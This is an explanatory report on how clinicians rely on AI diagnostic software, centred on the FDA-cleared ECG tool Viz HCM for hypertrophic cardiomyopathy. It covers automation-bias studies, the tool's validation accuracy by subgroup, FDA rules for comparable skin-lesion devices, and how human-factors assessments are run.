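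The ECG data from routine hospital work show a less consistent pattern. Physicians with under 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of the automated readings and those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, but those with more than 36 years changed only 28.4%. The most senior physicians may see different patients or no longer bother with small corrections. Years in practice are also a rough measure of skill at a particular task.

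Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, studied a decision much closer to choosing whether to follow up a flag. Their software, ADIS, searches a child's records for behaviour that matches the official criteria for autism, underlines the relevant sentences and suggests whether the child has the condition. They gave 21 clinicians and trainees four real cases each, two with ADIS and two without. The preprint uses the term "diagnostic accuracy", but the participants had to choose whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation, which is the same kind of choice a cardiologist has after receiving a flag.

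Overall, ADIS did not help. Participants made the right decision 24 out of 42 times with the software and 28 out of 42 times without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. When the software's suggestion was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time, while fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time.

Those percentages rest on four decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians. The statistical test behind them treated all 42 assisted decisions as independent, even though each person made two. There is also little sign that ADIS helped trainees when its suggestions were correct, as they made the correct decision 69% of the time with those suggestions and 65% of the time alone. Trained clinicians did worse with correct suggestions than alone, at 56% against 68%. Leroy and colleagues interpret this as scepticism that can become excessive, but the difference may be noise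 because the two groups contained only 16 and 22 decisions.

In one case, the researchers meant to remove any diagnosis from the records but accidentally left in a sentence stating that a child they called River had autism. ADIS suggested that River did not. Two of the six people who saw this suggestion made the right decision, compared with three of the six who reviewed the case without ADIS. A difference of one decision is almost no evidence about the software, but the case does show that people can overlook decisive evidence in a record even when they work without it.

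Participants were slightly more confident when ADIS was wrong than when it was right, averaging 1.40 and 1.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, so their confidence did not help them spot its errors. Nineteen of the 21 agreed that most people would learn to use the software quickly, but a clinician can find a tool easy to use without knowing when to doubt it.

### Fear of blame

If a cardiologist dismisses a flag and the patient later turns out to have hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM), a lawyer or hospital committee can find the flag in the record. A needless echocardiogram is unlikely to get anyone into trouble. The cardiologist therefore has a personal reason to follow flags, largely regardless of how accurate they are.

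The earlier threshold for a scan, a 2% chance of disease, assumed that missing a case is 50 times as bad as scanning a healthy person. Suppose that fear of blame makes a miss after a flag feel 200 times as bad. The threshold falls to 0.5%, and the cardiologist will scan flagged patients whose records make the disease very unlikely. Suppose also that a miss feels only 10 times as bad when no flag appeared, because the cardiologist can blame the software. The threshold rises to 9%, and the young woman with a 4.5% chance of HCM does not get a scan. These multipliers are invented, but they show how the desire to avoid blame can cause both errors even when the cardiologist estimates the risk accurately.

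There is little direct evidence on how clinicians come to rely on automated findings. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* comes closest, with interviews of clinicians about computerised ECG readings. One clinician recalled a tracing on which the machine had printed "STEMI", a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment, and said, "for the life of me, I could not see the STEMI". Others also described the stress of reading a diagnosis they could not find in the tracing. Such stress could plausibly lead clinicians to accept the machine's reading, but the interviews cannot establish how often this happens. Experiments with stored images are poorly suited to the question because radiologists face no blame for missing a cancer in a test set.

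In *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, a news item from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested that automation bias could decrease if users feel accountable for their own decisions. Much would depend on what a hospital holds them accountable for. Investigating only dismissed flags that turned out to be right would encourage doctors to scan every flagged patient to be safe. They would have more reason to read the records if the hospital checked whether those records supported the decision.

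### False flags and dismissal

All of these pressures make clinicians more likely to accept an output, but frequent false flags make them less likely to. Clinicians who receive too many alerts, most of them unimportant or wrong, gradually pay less attention to them, which is called alert fatigue.

Workload alone could produce this reliance. In the general-population example, 10,000 ECGs lead to 1,080 flags, of which 90 are correct. If reading a patient's records takes five minutes, checking every flag takes 90 hours, and nearly 83 of those hours are spent on people who do not have HCM. Each correct flag therefore takes an hour of a cardiologist's time before anyone has done a scan. That may be worthwhile for a disease that can kill, but the cardiologist opens record after record and usually finds nothing, and skimming is a natural response.

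Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025. The problems they list include frequent false alarms, which increased the burden of reviewing the AI's output and disrupted work. But false alarms can take up clinicians' time and irritate them without making them less attentive. To demonstrate alert fatigue, researchers would have to follow the same clinicians over weeks and find that they responded less often to correct alerts as false ones accumulated.

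Clinicians can also learn to dismiss software before it has given them a false alarm. In the interviews about ECG readings, most participants did not trust the current systems, and one called them "wildly inaccurate". Several had been told during training to ignore the automated reading, and one said this was probably the first thing anyone learns about interpreting an ECG. A cardiologist trained this way may give too little weight to a new HCM flag because of how older programs performed on a different task.

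Distrust of algorithms is also common outside cardiology. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for physicians, reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found "algorithm aversion", in which people override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. It is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. The experience that helps a radiologist reject wrong suggestions may therefore also make them more likely to reject correct ones.

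A US trial of language-model advice is consistent with this. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some physicians GPT-4 along with conventional resources and gave others only the conventional resources. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians' answers evidently left out much of what GPT-4 could have contributed.

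Underreliance is one explanation, but the physicians may also have asked poor questions, or the written cases may have suited a language model unusually well. The result seems at odds with the trial in Pakistan, where physicians' scores clearly depended on the quality of ChatGPT's advice. The two studies cannot be compared directly because the participants, training and presentation of the advice all differed. Both findings could still hold, because clinicians can rely too little on good advice and too much on bad advice. This fits Lee and See's notion of poor resolution, in which trust does not vary with how well the system is performing.

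A cardiologist using notification software could easily respond too little to flags and also be too easily reassured when there is no flag. After months of false flags, the cardiologist would learn to skim past notifications. Over the same months, hundreds of unflagged patients would really be healthy, so the cardiologist would also learn to assume that no flag means no problem. Asking the cardiologist to be more sceptical of the software would reduce this false reassurance but make the neglect of real flags worse.

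### From experiments to flags

Strong and colleagues classed 121 of their 140 studies as positive on the studies' own measures, a more favourable picture of AI in medicine than the experiments on wrong advice give alone. Among studies of screening and triage, 17 were positive, three neutral or mixed, and none negative. They warn against treating the total as a measure of effectiveness, partly because a positive result could consist of users accepting the tool. Clinicians who accept a tool too readily would then count in its favour. Only 57 of the 140 studies measured trust, and 41 of these did so mainly by asking people about it.

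Sánchez grades the evidence on the harms of reliance as a "signal", his term for findings that rest on single studies or on designs with serious gaps. The main experiments on wrong outputs support this grade.

| Experiment | Participants | Wrong outputs | Comparison with unaided decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of the last 40 mammograms | None |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 screening readers | 28 of 60 cases | Same readers, six weeks earlier |
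| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 physicians | 3 of 6 cases, for half the physicians | None |
| Leroy and colleagues | 21 clinicians and trainees | 2 of 8 cases | Same people, different cases |

The missing comparisons matter because a safeguard against overreliance should prevent errors that clinicians would not have made without the AI output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a larger simulation, with 223 health professionals, that did include a baseline. Correct AI advice raised their probability of an accurate decision by "a factor of ten", and incorrect advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. A tenfold rise in probability is possible only if people start at 10% or lower, so the figure probably refers to odds. Even so, the study supports the view that wrong advice makes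 clinicians' decisions worse.

The error rates in the table differ greatly from those of a real flag, with some higher and others lower. Researchers include many wrong outputs because they would otherwise need enormous samples. In the study by Taib and colleagues, the AI treated 20 cases as negative, and 14 of them were cancers. In the general-population example, only about one unflagged patient in 900 has HCM. A screening reader could discover within an hour that the AI misses cancers, while a cardiologist might work for years without learning of a missed case of HCM. Experiments may therefore underestimate how far clinicians come to rely on the absence of a flag.

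Most of the suggestions shown to the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study were correct, so following them usually led to the right answer. Clinicians whose flags are mostly false have more reason to start dismissing them than those radiologists did.

What counts as a mistake also differs, because a radiologist who copies a wrong rating has made an error, while a cardiologist who orders a scan after a false flag may not have. An assessor would need to show cardiologists cases in which the patient's record should change the decision, such as the man with the recent scan, and see whether it does. The assessor could adapt Leroy and colleagues' referral task for this, using many more cases and participants.

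Experiments with simulated patients also leave out most of what makes follow-up difficult. No one had to find an appointment for an echocardiogram, explain a false alarm to a worried patient or defend a missed diagnosis. People who don't face these burdens may recall too many patients. When Taib and colleagues' readers worked alone, they wrongly recalled most of the healthy women whose mammograms the AI would later mark.

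Finally, the readers in the mammography experiments knew that an AI had examined every image, and they looked at its marks, or the lack of them, while deciding. The young woman's cardiologist received no notification and may not know whether the software has analysed her ECG. If the software never received the recording, the absence of a flag carries no information about her heart, but it looks like a negative result to a cardiologist who assumes that the software analyses every ECG.

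## What a clinical validation study says about a flag

A cardiologist needs to know how accurate the software is to judge how much to trust a flag. For Viz HCM, the accuracy figures come from one study, which ran the software on old ECGs from patients whose hospital records showed whether they had HCM. This kind of testing is the first of the four special controls for the class.

### What FDA requires

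Under the first special control, the manufacturer must show that the device performs as intended in the conditions its users will meet. FDA requires a test on real-world data that the developers did not use to train the software, drawn from a representative group of patients. The data must come from at least three geographically diverse sites that supplied no training data. It must also include enough cases from important groups, such as women, people with other illnesses or patients recorded on a particular make of ECG machine, for the manufacturer to estimate the accuracy in each group and the uncertainty around it.

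The manufacturer must also describe how it decided which patients truly had the disease, show that the output is consistent across the full range of inputs, and report measures such as sensitivity and specificity. The results later appear on the device's label.

FDA sets no minimum for any of these measures. The manufacturer chooses its own performance goals and must justify them "in the context of risks associated with follow-up testing". Follow-up testing for HCM is mostly an ultrasound scan, so this wording emphasizes the small harm of scanning healthy people over the harm of missing sick ones. FDA reports no numerical goal for Viz HCM, so it is unclear how low the sensitivity could have been before the study counted as a failure.

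### The patients and their diagnoses

The study covered 3,196 cases from July 2017 to June 2022, 291 with HCM and 2,905 without. Two of the three hospitals are in the Boston area and the third is in nearby Salem, Massachusetts. The developers had trained the software on ECGs from a much wider area, using data from 301,106 patients in the United States, Israel, Germany and Brazil. FDA pointed to the racial diversity around the Boston hospitals, but "geographically diverse" overstates the range of three hospitals in one part of one state.

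About 9% of the patients in the study had HCM, a far higher share than in the general population. The researchers needed that higher share because a random sample of the same size would have contained about six people with the disease.

The researchers first sorted patients by the diagnosis codes in their hospital records. A single cardiologist then reviewed each patient's chart, along with any heart images, and confirmed HCM using either the Cornell or the Sokolow-Lyon criteria. Both are rules for inferring thick heart muscle from the size of ECG waves, which makes them an odd basis for checking software that reads the same ECG. If the cardiologist left out patients whose disease barely altered the tracing, the study missed some of the hardest cases and the reported sensitivity is too high. Large waves also can't distinguish HCM from the thickening that high blood pressure causes. FDA does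 not explain how the cardiologist weighed these criteria against the images.

A patient with no mention of HCM in their chart could count as healthy without ever having had a heart scan. Some of these patients probably had the disease without knowing it. If one person in 500 has HCM, about six of the 2,905 would have had it, and at its measured sensitivity the software would have flagged four of them. The study would have counted those four correct flags as false. To check the diagnoses, a second cardiologist reviewed 60 patients, half of them with HCM, but FDA does not report how often the two cardiologists agreed.

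A larger problem is that doctors had already diagnosed most or all of the 291 patients with HCM, while Viz HCM is meant to find patients doctors have missed. Doctors probably find the disease more easily when it is advanced or the ECG is very abnormal, so the software may do worse on undiagnosed patients.

### A hundred thousand routine ECGs

The software flagged 199 of the 291 patients with HCM, for a sensitivity of 68.4%. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well, was 62.8% to 73.5%. The software also flagged 25 of the 2,905 patients without HCM, for a specificity of 99.1% (95% confidence interval 98.7% to 99.4%).

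In the study, 199 of the 224 flags (89%) were correct. The share would be lower in a clinic, because the study contained so many patients with HCM. For a prevalence of 0.2%, or one person in 500, FDA gives a positive predictive value of 13.7% (10.1% to 19.9%). The figures for 100,000 patients are as follows.

| | HCM | No HCM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 137 | 859 | 996 |
| No flag | 63 | 98,941 | 99,004 |
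| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

About one Viz HCM flag in seven is correct, compared with one in 12 for the earlier hypothetical device. The share is higher, even though the disease is five times rarer here, because Viz HCM raises far fewer false flags. At this prevalence, small changes in specificity change the share greatly. It would be less than one in ten if specificity were 98.7%, the bottom of its confidence interval, and nearly one in five at 99.4%, the top.

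Of the patients without a flag, about one in 1,570 has HCM, compared with one in 500 before the software analysed anything.

A flag from Viz HCM multiplies the odds of disease by about 79 (the positive likelihood ratio), while the absence of a flag divides them by only about 3. For the hypothetical device, both factors were 9. A Viz HCM flag is therefore strong evidence for a disease that was very unlikely to begin with, and the absence of a flag is weak evidence against it.

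Both factors affect the decision to scan. If a scan is worthwhile when the chance of HCM is above 2%, as assumed earlier, a flag would justify one for anyone whose risk beforehand was more than about one in 4,000. Only firm evidence against HCM, such as a recent echocardiogram, could bring the risk that low. The absence of a flag would change the decision only for patients whose risk beforehand was between 2% and 6%. Patients above 6% need the scan whether or not the software raises a flag.

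### Patients with symptoms

Suppose a patient's breathlessness and fainting put the chance of HCM at 20%. Among 1,000 patients like this, 200 have the disease. The software flags 137 of them and misses 63. It also doesn't flag 793 of the 800 patients without HCM, so 63 of the 856 unflagged patients, or about 7%, have the disease. A doctor who sent all 856 home would miss HCM in about one in 14 of them.

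A flag in this group is correct about 95% of the time. The patient still needs the scan to measure how thick the muscle is and to check whether it obstructs blood flow. But a cardiologist who is nearly certain of the diagnosis before the scan is not overrelying on the flag. The same certainty about a flag from a routine ECG before a minor operation would be badly misplaced.

These calculations hold only if the software is as accurate for patients with symptoms as it was in the study. It might miss fewer cases of HCM in these patients, since their disease may be more advanced. It might also raise more false flags, because people who faint or become breathless often have another heart problem that alters the ECG. Most of the study's patients with HCM already had a diagnosis, so they probably resemble patients with symptoms more than people without them. The sensitivity is therefore less certain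 for routine screening, the software's main purpose, than when a doctor already suspects HCM.

The 24-year-old woman who fainted during exercise had a 30% chance of HCM before the software analysed her ECG. With the hypothetical device, the lack of a flag lowered this to 4.5%. With Viz HCM's published accuracy, it would still be 12%, so cancelling her scan would be even worse than it first appeared.

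### Who is more likely to be missed

FDA also reports accuracy for separate groups of patients. The hospital names below expand the initials in its tables.

| Group | Patients with HCM whom the software flagged | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brigham and Women's Hospital | 82 of 111 | 73.9% | 65.0% to 81.2% |
| Massachusetts General Hospital | 75 of 107 | 70.1% | 60.8% to 78.0% |
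| Salem Hospital | 42 of 73 | 57.5% | 46.1% to 68.2% |
| Women | 85 of 139 | 61.2% | 52.8% to 68.9% |
| Men | 114 of 152 | 75.0% | 67.5% to 81.2% |
| Under 40 | 32 of 38 | 84.2% | 69.2% to 92.9% |
| 40 to 65 | 84 of 131 | 64.1% | 55.6% to 71.8% |
| Over 65 | 83 of 122 | 68.0% | 59.3% to 75.7% |

The software missed 39% of the women with HCM and 25% of the men. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, but if the software were equally sensitive in both sexes, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The study made several such comparisons, though, which raises the chance that at least one would show a gap this large.

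The cause seems to be the software's cut-off for raising a flag. The software distinguished patients with HCM from those without it at least as well in women as in men. The AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, was 0.979 for women and 0.971 for men. But women reached the cut-off less often than men, whether or not they had HCM. Among healthy patients, 0.5% of women and 1.3% of men received a false flag. If HCM were equally common in both sexes, about 21% of women's flags and about 10% of men's would be correct. A cardiologist should therefore take a woman's flag more seriously than a man's, and be less reassured when she has none.

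The software was worse at telling patients apart at Salem, where its AUC was 0.948, compared with 0.982 and 0.986 at the Boston hospitals. Moving the cut-off would not fix that. Salem is a community hospital, more like the places where many people have a routine ECG than the large academic centres in Boston. For a clinician in a similar hospital, Salem's 57.5% may be a better guide than the headline 68.4%. With Salem's figures, the patient who began with a 20% risk would still have a risk of about 10% if the software raised no flag.

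The right figure for the young woman is harder to find because the software missed many cases among women but few among people under 40. Her risk without a flag is 14% if calculated from the accuracy for women and 6% if calculated from the accuracy for people under 40. FDA does not report results for women under 40, and an estimate for them would be very rough because only 38 patients, men and women combined, were in that age group. Both figures are well above the 2% threshold, so her cardiologist doesn't have to choose between them.

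Some groups were too small to estimate sensitivity precisely. The software flagged 20 of 31 Black patients with HCM, giving a confidence interval of 46.9% to 79.0%. It flagged all seven Hispanic patients with HCM, giving an interval of 59.6% to 105.0%. Sensitivity can't exceed 100%, but the statistical method can produce a higher limit when the sample is this small. The special control calls for "sufficient numbers of cases from important cohorts", but FDA accepted these numbers.

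A comparison involving people with high blood pressure would be the most useful to a cardiologist, because their thickened hearts can mimic HCM. The FDA mentions further analyses of patients with other illnesses and other ECG abnormalities but gives no results. If high blood pressure tripled the rate of false flags and 0.2% of these patients had HCM, only about one in 20 of their flags would be correct.

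### FDA's case for accepting the errors

FDA relies on Viz HCM's high specificity to address missed cases, but specificity does not measure missed cases. With 100% specificity, the software would still miss 63 of the 200 patients with HCM.

High specificity can make the problem worse. Software like this typically gives each ECG a score and flags those above a cut-off, so a higher cut-off produces fewer false flags but more missed cases. Suppose that Viz.ai lowered the cut-off until the sensitivity was 90% and the specificity 95%. The software would then find 180 of the 200 patients, 43 more than before, but it would raise 4,990 false flags instead of 859. These figures are invented, though the high AUC suggests that such a trade-off is possible. Cardiologists might well prefer the present setting, even though it misses more patients, because the extra false flags could lead them to ignore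 the correct ones.

FDA could have made a better argument from its own description of how clinicians should use the device. Viz HCM runs alongside ordinary care, and clinicians should not use its results to rule out follow-up. If they use it this way, a patient whom the software misses gets the same care as before the hospital bought it, so even with a sensitivity of 68%, the device helps some patients and leaves none worse off.

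The weakness is that a clinician may order less follow-up when no flag appears. Only evidence about clinicians' behaviour can show whether this happens, and the validation study had none. FDA's acceptance of the missed cases therefore depends heavily on the label and the human-factors assessment, more than its discussion of specificity suggests.

Its case for accepting false flags is stronger. HCM is hard to diagnose, many people who have it feel well, and an echocardiogram is safe. Finding the 137 patients takes 996 scans, or about seven for each case, compared with 500 if everyone were scanned. The main drawback is a longer wait for other patients who need the same machine.

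### What clinicians do with the output

Standalone accuracy can't determine how many patients with HCM get a scan. Suppose that without the software, doctors would order scans for 60 of the 200 people with HCM because of symptoms or family history, and that the software is as likely to flag these 60 as anyone else with the disease. The number of scans then depends on how doctors respond to the software.

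| What doctors do | Patients with HCM who get a scan |
|---|---|
| Ignore the software | 60 |
| Scan only flagged patients | 137 |
| Scan flagged patients and everyone they would have scanned anyway | 156 |

The sensitivity is 68.4% and the specificity 99.1% in every row. Doctors who scan only flagged patients leave the decision entirely to the software. As a result, 19 patients miss a scan that their doctors would otherwise have ordered, and these patients have the clearest reasons to be scanned.

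Yet a hospital that compared its results before and after buying the software would see that the number of cases found had more than doubled, from 60 to 137, and would have no reason to suspect overreliance. Flags bring in so many patients whom nobody suspected of having HCM that the overall increase can hide the harm.

To measure what clinicians do, researchers have to include them in the study. In a multi-reader, multi-case study, several clinicians each assess the same set of patients with and without the software, usually weeks apart so that they forget the first round. Taib and colleagues' mammography experiment used this design. Because each clinician's results are compared with their own, a small group can be enough to detect a change. Researchers can instead randomly assign clinicians to work with or without the software, which avoids showing anyone the same patient twice but requires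 more participants. Both designs can use stored cases, so researchers can run them well before a trial in live care.

A cardiologist who is given stored ECGs and told to look for HCM is more alert to the disease than one in an ordinary clinic. A study that tests notification software this way would therefore overstate how many cases doctors find alone and understate what the flags add.

### The stricter rule for skin-lesion software

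For some devices, FDA does require a comparison of clinicians with and without the software. Its March 2026 Federal Register order, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices*, moved two kinds of skin-cancer device from Class III to Class II. The existing products were MelaFind, which uses images taken at several wavelengths of light, and Nevisense, which measures the skin's electrical resistance. Dermatologists use them when deciding whether to biopsy a spot that already looks suspicious.

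| | Skin-lesion devices (2026 order) | Cardiology notification software |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with the device | Must be more accurate than clinicians without it | No requirement |
| Sensitivity of the device alone | At least 90% for lesions likely to spread, unless the manufacturer justifies less on clinical grounds | No minimum |
| Surveillance after clearance | Required unless FDA finds the earlier data sufficient | No requirement in the special controls |

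In the Federal Register order, FDA also corrects the reasoning about missed cases, stating that high sensitivity can reduce the risk of false negatives. Sensitivity is the right measure for that risk.

FDA added the 90% floor and the surveillance after an expert panel met in July 2022. Most of the panel thought there was too little information about the devices' performance in real use to write special controls, and some wanted to keep the devices in Class III. FDA disagreed but acknowledged that doctors' accuracy with a device may change over time or differ from the results of a study on past cases. The same concern applies to a cardiologist who has received flags for a year.

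The order gives overreliance as an example of improper use and defines it more narrowly than the cardiology class does, as using the output alone to decide what to do with a patient. FDA relies mainly on human-factors assessment and labelling to prevent this, as it does in cardiology. But comparing doctors with and without the device adds some protection, because a device that caused more errors than it prevented would fail.

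FDA has not explained why the cardiology class lacks such a requirement. One plausible reason is that a dermatologist has already noticed the spot and must decide about it, whereas an HCM flag usually points to a disease nobody was considering. Doctors who aren't looking for HCM will find very little of it, so almost any software would outperform them. FDA made a similar distinction in the skin order, saying it would need more data before accepting those devices for general screening or triage.

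The distinction does not hold for the young woman, because her cardiologist already suspected HCM and had booked a scan, much as a dermatologist is already suspicious of a mole. The absence of a flag then serves as a second opinion on an existing decision, so the skin-lesion rules fit better than the rules for notification software.

DermaSensor is a handheld device for checking skin lesions. Its manufacturer, also called DermaSensor, says it helps doctors who are not dermatologists decide whether to refer a patient with a suspicious lesion, which makes it closer to notification software. FDA (2024) created a separate class for it. The main study covered 1,579 lesions from 1,005 patients at 22 primary care centres. Dermatology Times' *AI Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care* reports a sensitivity of 95.5% for the device and 83% for primary care doctors.

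Those percentages compare the device alone with doctors alone. A doctor who uses the device could do better than both by referring every lesion that either the doctor or the device flags, or could ignore the device and stay at 83%. The manufacturer, DermaSensor, also studied doctors using the device, and announced in 2025 that the device halved the number of skin cancers they missed. If they started by missing 17%, as in the first comparison, they would still miss about 8% or 9% with the device, nearly twice as many as the device missed alone. That would mean they overruled some of its correct warnings. The company's claim is also of limited value without the number of healthy people referred, because a doctor who refers everybody misses no cancers.

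Overreliance could go undetected even under a rule like the one for skin-lesion devices. In the example of the 200 people with HCM, doctors who scanned only flagged patients found more than twice as many cases as doctors without the software, so they would probably pass a test of superior accuracy. To detect overreliance, a study would have to examine the patients the software got wrong, especially those who had good reasons for a scan but no flag.

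Such a study would not need to be very large. Researchers could give cardiologists the records of patients like the young woman and tell half of them that the software had raised no flag. If 95% of the cardiologists who weren't told this ordered a scan, about 140 decisions in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 85% among those who were. The study would need more decisions if each cardiologist made several, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

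## How a human-factors assessment is carried out

In a human-factors assessment, the manufacturer looks for anything about the device that could lead users into a dangerous error, tries to fix it, and then checks the finished product with a small group. Viz.ai tested the usability of Viz HCM on 16 people. Researchers would need about 280 decisions to find out whether cardiologists cancel scans because no flag appeared, but a human-factors assessment has a different purpose, so the test could be much smaller.

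The third special control requires manufacturers to assess the risk of misinterpretation among the intended users in their intended setting. FDA doesn't specify a method in the control, so manufacturers turn to FDA's main human-factors guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), and the international standard IEC 62366-1, which sets out much the same process under the name "usability engineering". Viz.ai followed both the guidance and the standard.

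FDA's August 2026 revision of its guidance left the process almost unchanged. According to Research Collective, FDA updated the definitions, shortened the part on documentation and removed a model outline for reports. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) also reports no fundamental change in what FDA expects of the final user test. The 2016 text is therefore still a good account of how an assessment works. The guidance is not legally binding, so a manufacturer may use another method that meets the legal requirements.

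### Users, setting and interface

The manufacturer begins by describing who will use the device, where they will use it, and the interface they will see and touch. FDA counts the instructions and any training as part of that interface. For a notification app, the interface includes the phone's vibration, the wording of the notification, the ECG display, and the manual.

The setting affects whether users notice and understand a notification. The FDA mentions noise, poor light, clutter and distraction. A cardiologist might receive a flag for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM) while examining another patient, glance at it and mean to come back to it. A manufacturer that assumed that users work at a quiet desk would probably miss this risk in every later step of the assessment.

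The manufacturer also decides how many user groups to define. FDA treats groups as distinct if they do different tasks or if their knowledge and experience could affect how they use the device. Cardiologists and family doctors who both receive flags would probably be two groups, because a cardiologist can judge the tracing and has treated patients with HCM, while a family doctor may never have knowingly seen a patient with the disease.

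### Finding the errors that matter

The manufacturer then writes the use-related risk analysis, a table that lists each user task, the ways it can go wrong, the resulting harm and the measure that controls the risk. Engineers usually rate a risk by combining how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. For use errors, FDA advises rating mainly by severity, because the likelihood is very hard to estimate and nobody foresees some errors until a user makes them. A task can therefore be critical even if the error is very rare.

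FDA uses a blood glucose meter to illustrate a list of tasks. The user inserts a test strip, pricks a finger, applies the blood, waits and reads the number. FDA also counts interpreting the number and deciding what to do next as tasks, although neither involves touching the meter. By the same logic, deciding whether to order an echocardiogram is a task for a user of notification software, even though the cardiologist makes that decision outside the app.

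A team can search for errors in two directions. In a failure mode and effects analysis, it starts with each user action and considers how it could go wrong. In a fault tree analysis, it starts with a hazard and works back to the causes. A team that works through the app screen by screen will see that a cardiologist could overlook a flag, but may never consider a patient with HCM whom the software failed to flag. It will reach that patient quickly if it starts with the hazard "a patient with HCM never gets a scan", because the software misses nearly a third of cases.

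FDA also wants the analysis to include every risk behind the warnings in the labelling. For the cardiology class, the labelling has to warn users against ruling out follow-up because no finding appeared, so the analysis should include that error however the team searches for risks.

The recommended columns appear in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026), the slides from a public briefing by two members of FDA's human-factors team. The two entries below are for a notification app, with the columns shown as rows. Both are invented examples, not taken from Viz.ai's analysis.

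| | Illustration 1: a flag appears | Illustration 2: no flag appears |
|---|---|---|
| User task | Open the flag and review the ECG and the patient's records | Decide on follow-up for a patient with symptoms or a family history |
| Possible use error | Dismisses the flag, or puts it aside and forgets it | Cancels a planned echocardiogram, or never orders one, because no flag appeared |
| Hazardous situation | HCM stays undiagnosed despite a correct flag | HCM stays undiagnosed after the software misses it |
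| Potential harm | Dangerous heart rhythm, possibly death | Dangerous heart rhythm, possibly death |
| Severity of harm | Serious | Serious |
| Critical task? | Yes | Yes |
| Risk control measure | The flag stays on a list until the user records a decision | A warning that the absence of a flag does not rule out follow-up |
| How to test the measure | Simulated use: the flag arrives while the cardiologist is doing other work | Simulated use: records that call for a scan, with no flag; a question about what the absence of a flag means |

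The August revision may make the second entry easier to leave out. In 2016, FDA defined a task as an action or set of actions that a user performs to achieve a goal, which clearly covers cancelling a scan. The new definition refers to interactions with the device, so it is narrower for a decision that involves no contact with the device, although Research Collective calls it broader.

A manufacturer would be stretching the term "abnormal use" if it excluded the case of a cardiologist who reads the warning and still cancels the scan. The revised definition covers a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that no further reasonable change to the interface could control. The cardiologist has acted deliberately and against the instructions, but she is trying to use the device sensibly, and the manufacturer can probably do more than print a warning. FDA also asks manufacturers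 to evaluate misuse that they can reasonably foresee, and an error that every label in the class has to cover is clearly foreseeable.

### Testing and changing prototypes

The manufacturer tests early versions of the device with users and changes whatever misleads them. FDA calls this formative evaluation. In a cognitive walk-through, a researcher guides participants through using the device and asks them to explain their thinking as they go. In simulated use, participants work more independently, for example with a set of patient records and a phone that receives flags. The manufacturer's own employees may take part, but FDA warns that they may know the device too well or hesitate to criticise it.

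Suppose a cardiologist reads a draft notification aloud and adds, "So he has HCM." The developers learn from this remark that the wording sounds like a diagnosis, and they can reword it and try again the following week. If they discovered this in the final test, they would have to change the design and repeat the test, which would be much more expensive.

The FDA ranks the possible remedies. The best is a design that removes the hazard, such as a connector that fits only the right socket. Next come protective measures, such as an alert. Instructions and training come last, because people forget them or don't have them to hand. This ranking is hard to apply to notification software. Developers can redesign a flag that cardiologists overlook, but they can't design the software to stop a cardiologist from cancelling an appointment in the hospital's booking system.

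### The validation test

Once the design is final, the manufacturer runs the human-factors validation test. FDA sets four conditions: the participants represent the real users, they perform every critical task, they use the final interface, and the circumstances are realistic enough for the results to apply to actual use. Participants should live in the United States and normally should not be the manufacturer's employees.

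The participants work without help. They may consult the instructions if real users would have them, but nobody tells them to. They don't think aloud, as they might in a walk-through, because people don't do that at work. If real users would be trained, the participants get the same training and then take a break of an hour to several days, so that they forget about as much as real users would.

The manufacturer decides beforehand what counts as success on each task. An observer then watches people perform the tasks that involve visible actions. For example, the observer can record whether a cardiologist opens the flagged ECG.

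Other tasks depend on what the user understands, so the assessor tests them with knowledge questions. FDA gives the example of a device that nobody should use in an oxygen-rich room, a danger that would be hard to recreate in a test. FDA wants the questions to be open and neutral. The assessor can ask "What does this notification tell you about the patient?" but should avoid "Is this notification a diagnosis?" because it suggests the answer.

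An assessor can easily simulate the absence of a flag by handing a cardiologist the young woman's records and asking what should happen next. A knowledge question would be a poor substitute, because people who know the rule may still break it. FDA describes a hypothetical test of a glucose meter in which participants had read the warning about infection but still skipped the disinfectant wipe, explaining, "that's just not how I do it".

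Observers also record close calls, in which a user struggles or makes an error but recovers before it could cause harm. A cardiologist who dismisses a flag, hesitates, and goes back to open it has had a close call. Another cardiologist might not go back, so the assessor treats the episode as a sign of a problem.

After the tasks, the assessor interviews the participants, asking first about the device in general and then about each error or difficulty. Some participants will not have noticed their errors, and others will have made none but can point to something confusing.

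FDA also expects the manufacturer to justify how many times each participant uses the device. A single session is a limited test of notification software because it can't reproduce the months of experience through which cardiologists learn to trust the absence of a flag. FDA allows testing in actual use, or as part of a clinical study, when simulation is inadequate.

### The basis for 15 users

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group. The number comes from a 2003 study by Faulkner, who had 60 people with varying computer experience use a piece of software and recorded the problems they met. She drew 100 samples at each of several sizes from the results. A sample of five people found 86% of the known problems on average, but the worst sample found only 55%. With 15 people, the average was 97% and the worst was 90%. Doubling the sample to 30 added only two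 percentage points to the average.

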